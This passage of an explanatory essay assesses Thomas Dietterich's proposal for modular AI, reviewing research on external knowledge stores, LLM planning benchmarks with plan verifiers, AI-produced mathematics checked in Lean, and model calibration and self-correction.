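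Their model, which has 382 million parameters (roughly, weights), wrote short biographies in which 31.9% of the facts were verified, after a penalty for very short answers. An ordinary model of the same size and training scored 14.0%, and Meta's Llama 2, about eighteen times the size of theirs, scored 34.0%. The gain is large for such a small model, but the result is still far from the "No hallucinations" on Dietterich's slide. The design also covers only half of his loop, because the language model reads from the store but never writes to it.

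Ordinary retrieval did better on another test, which asked models to complete factual statements. A 355-million-parameter model given whole Wikipedia articles scored 75.8%, compared with 58.7% for one using triples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that full passages may cover more.

### Do the facts have to be triples?

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, is the best test so far of Dietterich's idea, and its results count against storing facts in a knowledge graph. It replaces the triples with short passages of ordinary text, each linked to its source document. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker instead of writing out a query, and the program uses the network's internal state at that moment to find the closest entry. The scores below are for models with 360 million parameters, trained on the same Wikipedia text.

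| Where the facts are | TriviaQA (general trivia) | PopQA (obscure subjects) | SimpleQA Verified (hard questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| In a store of triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| In a store of free text | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
| In a store of free text, switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The last row matters most for Dietterich's argument. Without the store, the model does about as badly as one that never had it, so the facts are outside the weights. People can also make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry, without retraining. On these points, Dietterich was right about what separating knowledge from the language model would achieve.

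But free text beat triples by a wide margin. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the free-text store had about 240 million entries against 145 million for the triples, and the search method changed as well. Still, the free-text store was larger partly because its facts didn't have to fit into triples. The drawback of free text is that a program can't easily check whether a station has two owners, as it can in a graph.

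A version trained on more web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, above the public score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't make it the better-informed model overall, because the benchmark is meant to test a model's memory and the small model had access to a store of Wikipedia facts. Feldman and colleagues also tested mostly Wikipedia-style knowledge, and nobody knows yet how well the method works in a model hundreds of times larger.

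Companies have tried a different kind of separation, in which the store holds numbers instead of readable text. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues described Engram, a module developed at DeepSeek and Peking University that uses the last two or three tokens to look up an entry in a huge table. An ordinary network may need six layers of computation to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the table is meant to make that computation unnecessary.

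They compared a model with Engram to one without it, each with 26.7 billion parameters and the same amount of computation per token. Engram raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.4 to 60.4. The score on a set of reasoning problems rose more, from 50.9 to 55.9, while the PopQA score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss may have occurred because the model was never trained without the table, but that would not easily explain the gap between the two kinds of test.

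Apple's version fetches a block of extra weights that suits the topic. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) asked a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. Adding memory about a tenth of the model's size raised accuracy from 17% to 83% on the elements that its training text mentioned least. This addresses the weakness on rare facts that McCoy and colleagues had found in GPT-4.

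Neither company's store gives Dietterich what he most wanted. An editor can't read who owns KTNV in Engram's table, because the entries are strings of numbers and different phrases can share an entry. Apple's blocks are easier to trace to a group of training documents, but each block still mixes many facts.

### Conversation as a pair of plans

A system needs more than facts to keep a conversation on track, so Dietterich adds a situation model. It records the system's goals and its plan for the conversation, what the system has worked out about the user's plan, what each side believes and has asserted, and how the conversation so far has served both plans.

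Two components use it in turn. An encoder uses the conversation to update the current situation model so that it reflects the user's latest remark. A decoder then extends the system's plan, retrieves relevant knowledge from the graph and produces the next reply.

Suppose a user asks what time tonight's game starts on KTNV, but the game is on NBC. The encoder records that the user wants to watch the game and thinks it is on KTNV. The decoder looks up KTNV, finds that it is an ABC station, and plans to correct the mistake before giving the time. A system that answered only the literal question might give a time and leave the user watching the wrong channel.

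Dietterich would train the encoder and decoder together to predict the next phrase of a conversation. But transcripts record what people said, not what they were planning, so this training would not force the situation model to contain the speakers' real goals and beliefs. It could contain anything that helped with the prediction. Developers would probably need to label goals in some conversations or find another way to check the situation model. Otherwise, it could become as hard to inspect as the weights it was supposed to improve on.

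### What he concedes

Dietterich acknowledges that the graph assumes "a single, coherent, true model of the world", even though people disagree, scientific evidence can be inconclusive, and cultures differ. He suggests building several small worlds, each consistent, or supporting each claim with an argument from the evidence. Either way, the system would have to judge how far to trust its sources. He notes that Google has a team rating websites and has been fighting spammers for years, and he thinks language models are making the problem worse.

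Some knowledge also doesn't fit into triples. A general rule such as "a station that changes networks will change its evening programmes" applies to any station and has a condition and a consequence. An action has preconditions, results, side effects and costs. Continuous processes are even harder to represent. A triple can state that a battery is at 40%, but that will soon be false, and it is more useful to know how fast the battery drains and what happens when it is empty.

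These gaps are serious because planning depends on this kind of knowledge. A system can't plan much if it stores who owns every television station in Nevada but not what happens when someone turns one off.

### The case against building in structure

Critics of hand-structured knowledge usually point to Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements. Lenat started it because the expert systems of the day were brittle. He liked to describe a medical program that, given the details of a rusty car, would diagnose measles. But fixing this required people to anticipate and write down an enormous amount of what everybody knows. When Lenat was interviewed for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, his team had been at it for close to forty years and was still working on it.

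Dietterich's design avoids the worst of this because he wants programs to fill the graph and, according to Oregon State University's announcement, would combine machine learning with engineering. On MLST's *The ChatGPT Paradox* (2024), a podcast whose references include Cyc and NELL, he argued for knowledge graphs and for connecting language models to formal reasoning systems. Automatic extraction addresses the objection about labour but doesn't fully address the one about brittleness, because someone still has to decide what counts as a fact and what form it takes. It also creates a new risk, since a language model that fills the graph can add its own hallucinations, which then look like genuine records.

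Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader objection in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their systems, which were eventually beaten by general methods that used more computing power. On this view, Dietterich's eight boxes are one more human theory of how thinking works. Dietterich's closest reply is his later claim that industry has already run the big experiment with statistical learning, and the result is not good enough.

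The experiments support Sutton's argument as it applies to storing knowledge in triples, but not as it applies to keeping knowledge in a separate memory. Feldman and colleagues did better when they imposed less structure and let the model learn how to search. But external memory can also take advantage of more hardware. Cheng and colleagues enlarged Engram's table from about 258,000 entries to 10 million, and prediction error kept falling along a predictable curve with no extra computation per token. With the total number of parameters fixed, models performed best when about 20% to 25% of the spare capacity went to the table, and giving the table all of it hurt reasoning.

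The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an older objection. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) quotes him as saying that "our botany constrains our astronomy". He meant that any piece of knowledge might matter when someone decides what to believe, so no sealed-off module can make that decision. The paper also notes that there is no clear line between understanding a driver's mind and understanding parking spots.

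Fodor's argument doesn't rule out Dietterich's components, because they can all exchange information, but it does imply that they are likely to fail at finding the right fact at the right time. Feldman and colleagues' model had this problem. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and few came from misusing the right one. Forcing the model to look something up before answering raised scores by as much as 9.3 points, so it had often failed to look things up when it needed to.

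### Are agents already modular?

Most people who use a modular system in 2026 are using an agent, a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools. Dietterich listed early versions, such as ChatGPT's plugins, among industry's existing efforts, not as examples of his design. But in January 2024 he discussed retrieval as "a sort of memory module" on TWIML AI (2024), and Mahowald and colleagues count calls to calculators and planners as a form of built-in modularity.

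Agents partly match his diagram. Web search supplies facts from outside the weights, saved notes serve as a rough episodic memory, and a program that runs code or checks proofs can do formal reasoning. The situation model is usually just the conversation text and perhaps a to-do list. One network still handles language and common sense, does most of the planning, controls when to use a tool and evaluates the results.

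That network also stores its own copy of the facts. If a developer turns off an agent's search tool, the agent still answers from its weights, whereas the small model with the free-text store loses much of its accuracy on factual tests when the store is off. So agents still have the problem Dietterich described in 2024, in which old knowledge in the weights interferes with what the search returns. But the duplicate knowledge also helps an agent choose what to look up. For example, a model that has learned a lot about television can infer that a question about tonight's game depends on which TV network a station belongs to, and search for that.

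## Was he right that language models plan badly and do not monitor themselves?

Dietterich was right about planning when he gave the talk, but the best language models of 2026 plan about as well as specialized planning software. They have also solved hard problems in mathematics and physics. They are less reliable at detecting their own mistakes, and outside programs still do much of the checking.

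### The block-stacking test

Dietterich's evidence on planning comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). They tested models on standard puzzles from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions. Each puzzle gives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, the changes it makes. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and the goal is true at the end.

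In Blocks World, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, yellow sits on orange and red sits on blue, and the goal is to put orange on red. The shortest valid plan has four steps.

| Step | Action | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift yellow off orange | The hand is empty and nothing is on yellow |
| 2 | Put yellow on the table | The hand is holding yellow |
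| 3 | Pick up orange | The hand is empty and nothing is on orange |
| 4 | Put orange on red | The hand is holding orange and nothing is on red |

A plan that starts by picking up the orange block is invalid, because the yellow block is on top of it. GPT-4 solved this problem but took two unnecessary steps to move the red block to the table.

The test had 600 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks each, and 200 logistics problems in which trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities. The prompts explained the rules in English, and some included a solved example. GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocks World problems with an example and 35% without one. It solved 14% of the logistics problems with an example and 7.5% without one. The researchers also gave 50 people one Blocks World problem each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan. They did not test people on logistics.

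Two obvious remedies did little. When prompted to write down the position of every block before each move, GPT-4 solved 36% of the problems. GPT-3 reached only 20% after extra training on 1,000 solved problems.

The researchers then disguised the Blocks World problems by changing the names, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The logic was the same, but GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 problems without an example and 26 with one. The researchers concluded that its earlier successes probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning. They did not test people on the disguised problems, which people would probably have found harder too, but a score close to zero is still strong evidence for their conclusion about GPT-4.

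### A program that checks the plan

Dietterich's slides also show a partial remedy from the same study, a plan verifier called VAL. Given the rules, the starting situation and the goal, VAL checks a proposed plan step by step. If a plan began by picking up orange in the problem above, VAL would report that orange was not clear. The researchers added the error report to GPT-4's prompt and let it try again, up to 15 times.

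They did this with 150 problems that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each of three sets. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 in Blocks World, 35 in logistics and five in the disguised version. The successful Blocks World attempts needed 3.7 rounds of feedback on average. If the same success rate held for all its failures, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of the Blocks World problems.

VAL can reject a bad plan, but GPT-4 still has to produce a good one, and it rarely did on the disguised problems. So Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planner that repairs a draft until it is valid. In Blocks World, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 starting from nothing. The draft did not help on the disguised problems.

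This is good evidence for Dietterich's advice to combine language models with formal tools. But VAL and LPG need someone to write out the rules in a formal language. That is easy for stacking blocks and much harder for planning a wedding, where nobody has a complete list of the possible actions and their effects.

### Models that reason before they answer

In September 2024, a few months after Dietterich spoke in Nyeri, OpenAI released a preview of o1, one of the first reasoning models. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, but DeepSeek described this method when it released R1.

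In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran o1-preview on the same 600 problems within about a week of the model's release. By then the collection was known as PlanBench. The table shows scores on prompts without a solved example, except that the bottom two rows come from a later study with a different set-up.

| Model | Blocks World | Disguised Blocks World |
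|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 97% |

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the last two results in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. They used 50 problems in each of three runs and had another language model mark the plans, so small differences from the earlier scores mean little.

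GPT-5.4's 33% is surprisingly low. Across the study's four PlanBench tasks, it averaged 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, averaged 77%. OpenAI lets developers choose how much a model reasons before answering, and a low setting could explain the result. If so, the same model can plan well or badly depending on how much it reasons first.

PlanBench had become too easy for the best models, but longer problems were still hard in 2024. o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the shorter problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds and cost $42 per hundred problems.

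The most demanding later test is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools. Three conventional planners had half an hour per problem on an ordinary processor.

| System | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
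|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, so these models must make very few mistakes per step or correct them as they go.

The disguised problems are also evidence against Dietterich's claim to Mitchell in March 2026 that models can state general rules but cannot apply them. The prompt gave the rules in meaningless names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro applied them correctly in most of the problems. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the four it did not recognize, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 without the disguise.

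The language models do not beat conventional planners in every domain. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while the best planner for that domain solved 34. The test accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest one, and they use far less energy.

Corrêa and colleagues used VAL only to check the finished plans, so the models planned without its help. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 problems, and a user without a verifier would have trouble telling its bad plans from its good ones. Dietterich's advice to attach a verifier therefore still makes sense. In 2023 GPT-4 needed VAL to find most plans, but the newer models mainly need it so that people know which plans to trust.

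Training reasoning models also depends on automatic checking, since a program has to mark the answers. In that sense, checking has moved from when a model is used to when it is trained. Dietterich proposed a permanent planning component, but the companies got much of the benefit by using checkers to train a single network.

### Mathematics and physics in 2026

Dietterich complains in his slide of poor reasoning as well as poor planning, but results from 2026 have made the complaint about reasoning outdated. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems, all from an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted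 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. Lean lets people write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can check every step, roughly as VAL does for plans.

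A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. In a complete Lean proof, the faulty step would have failed the check.

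Lean checks only the statement someone has typed in, though. Xena gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper.

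We cannot tell from the code attached to a finished paper whether the model needed the checker to find the proof. In other cases the checker was clearly central. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Mathematicians had found the argument in the 1990s, so the model's job was to fill in every detail. This took 13 million lines of code, more than any person could check by reading.

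In November, AI wrote a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how people rushed to check the proof with a program he had just written, which comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. The model did the reasoning, but people needed outside software to agree quickly that it was right.

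A physics benchmark is a cleaner test of what models can do without a verifier. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could search the web and write scripts, but it got no automated feedback on whether its answer was right. It got 49 correct at an average cost of under $3, and 46 when it could not use the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' own solutions.

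Because the model could run scripts, it did not have to do the arithmetic itself. Dietterich would count that as calling an external tool. But the model chose the method, wrote the scripts and interpreted the output, which is most of what he meant by reasoning.

### Knowing what it does not know

Calibration is one part of metacognition, or self-monitoring. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability of being right, 70% of them are right.

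OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 includes two calibration curves, which Dietterich reproduces. The company gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. It then grouped the options by probability and counted how many in each group were correct. After the text-prediction stage of training, GPT-4's probabilities differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After further training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, the gap was about seven points.

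In that method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly, while trying to change its probabilities as little as possible. This process does not reward the model for giving a probability of 70% to answers that are right 70% of the time. If raters like one kind of answer, training raises its probability, whether or not the new probability is more accurate.

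Dietterich writes that this training "seriously damages output calibration", and the curves support him for GPT-4 on this test. But they also count against his larger argument, because GPT-4 was well calibrated before the extra training, without any separate component for self-monitoring. The problem came from a later stage of training, which developers can change without changing the architecture.

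Calibration is also a weaker property than it may seem. On a test with four options per question, a model that assigned each option a 25% probability would be perfectly calibrated, even though its probabilities would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. And the curves are based on probabilities inside the network, which ChatGPT users do not normally see.

In 2024 Dietterich also discussed uncertainty quantification, the attempt to measure how unsure a model is. A simple method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If ten attempts to name Karen Lynch's state give California, Oregon, Texas and Rhode Island, the system should decline to answer or search the web. The method has to compare meaning rather than wording, because "She works in Rhode Island" and "Rhode Island" are the same answer. But a model that has learned something false may give the same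 wrong answer ten times.

An ensemble sends the question to several different models instead, so a mistake that only one of them makes will show up as a disagreement. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can all repeat the same popular misconception. Both methods need only a short program around the language model, so they are very small versions of the monitoring component in Dietterich's diagram.

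### Catching its own mistakes

Early reasoning models were poor at recognizing impossible problems. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocks World problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The o1-preview model identified 27 as impossible, produced a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without an explanation for the other 19. When the names in solvable problems were replaced with random strings, it also called 11.5% of those problems impossible.

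That second mistake still occurred in 2026. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra failed four of the 50 physics problems, and it wrongly rejected two of those four as impossible.

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models notice errors in their own work. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models he tested could often correct the mistake when it came from the user, but on average they failed to correct it 64.5% of the time when it appeared in their own answer. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced these failures by 89.3%, so the models had much of the ability to find the error but often did not use it unprompted. Tsui suggests that their training data contained few examples of people correcting themselves, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for fixing its mistakes.

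Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a different kind of self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The correct answers are hard to explain as guesses, since the concept appeared nowhere in the prompt, but the ability is too unreliable to depend on for self-monitoring.

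These experiments suggest that one network can do some self-monitoring, so a separate module is not strictly necessary. They also show why one might still be useful, because a model may not stop to check, while a verifier such as VAL applies its rules every time.

In Dietterich's design, the metacognition component also coordinates the other parts. La Malfa and colleagues built such a system for planning. A language model turns a problem in English into a formal description and sends it to a conventional planner. It then reads the error messages and selects which of several specialized agents should fix the description. With this system, GPT-5.4's score on the disguised Blocks World problems rose from 33% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it already solved 97% alone.

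The system didn't help GPT-5.4 with every kind of planning. On problems about planning trips between cities, GPT-5.4 solved 5% alone and 3% with the planner. Those problems mostly involve fitting dates and flights together, and the researchers say their approach still struggles with such constraints. The coordinator was itself a language model, so the planner was the separate part that made the difference on the problems where the system did help.

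Chandra and colleagues describe a harder kind of coordination that physicists do all the time. When a problem turns out to be too difficult, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are not good at this, but they have no measurements to support the claim. A plan verifier would not help, because there is no formal rule for when to give up on a question.
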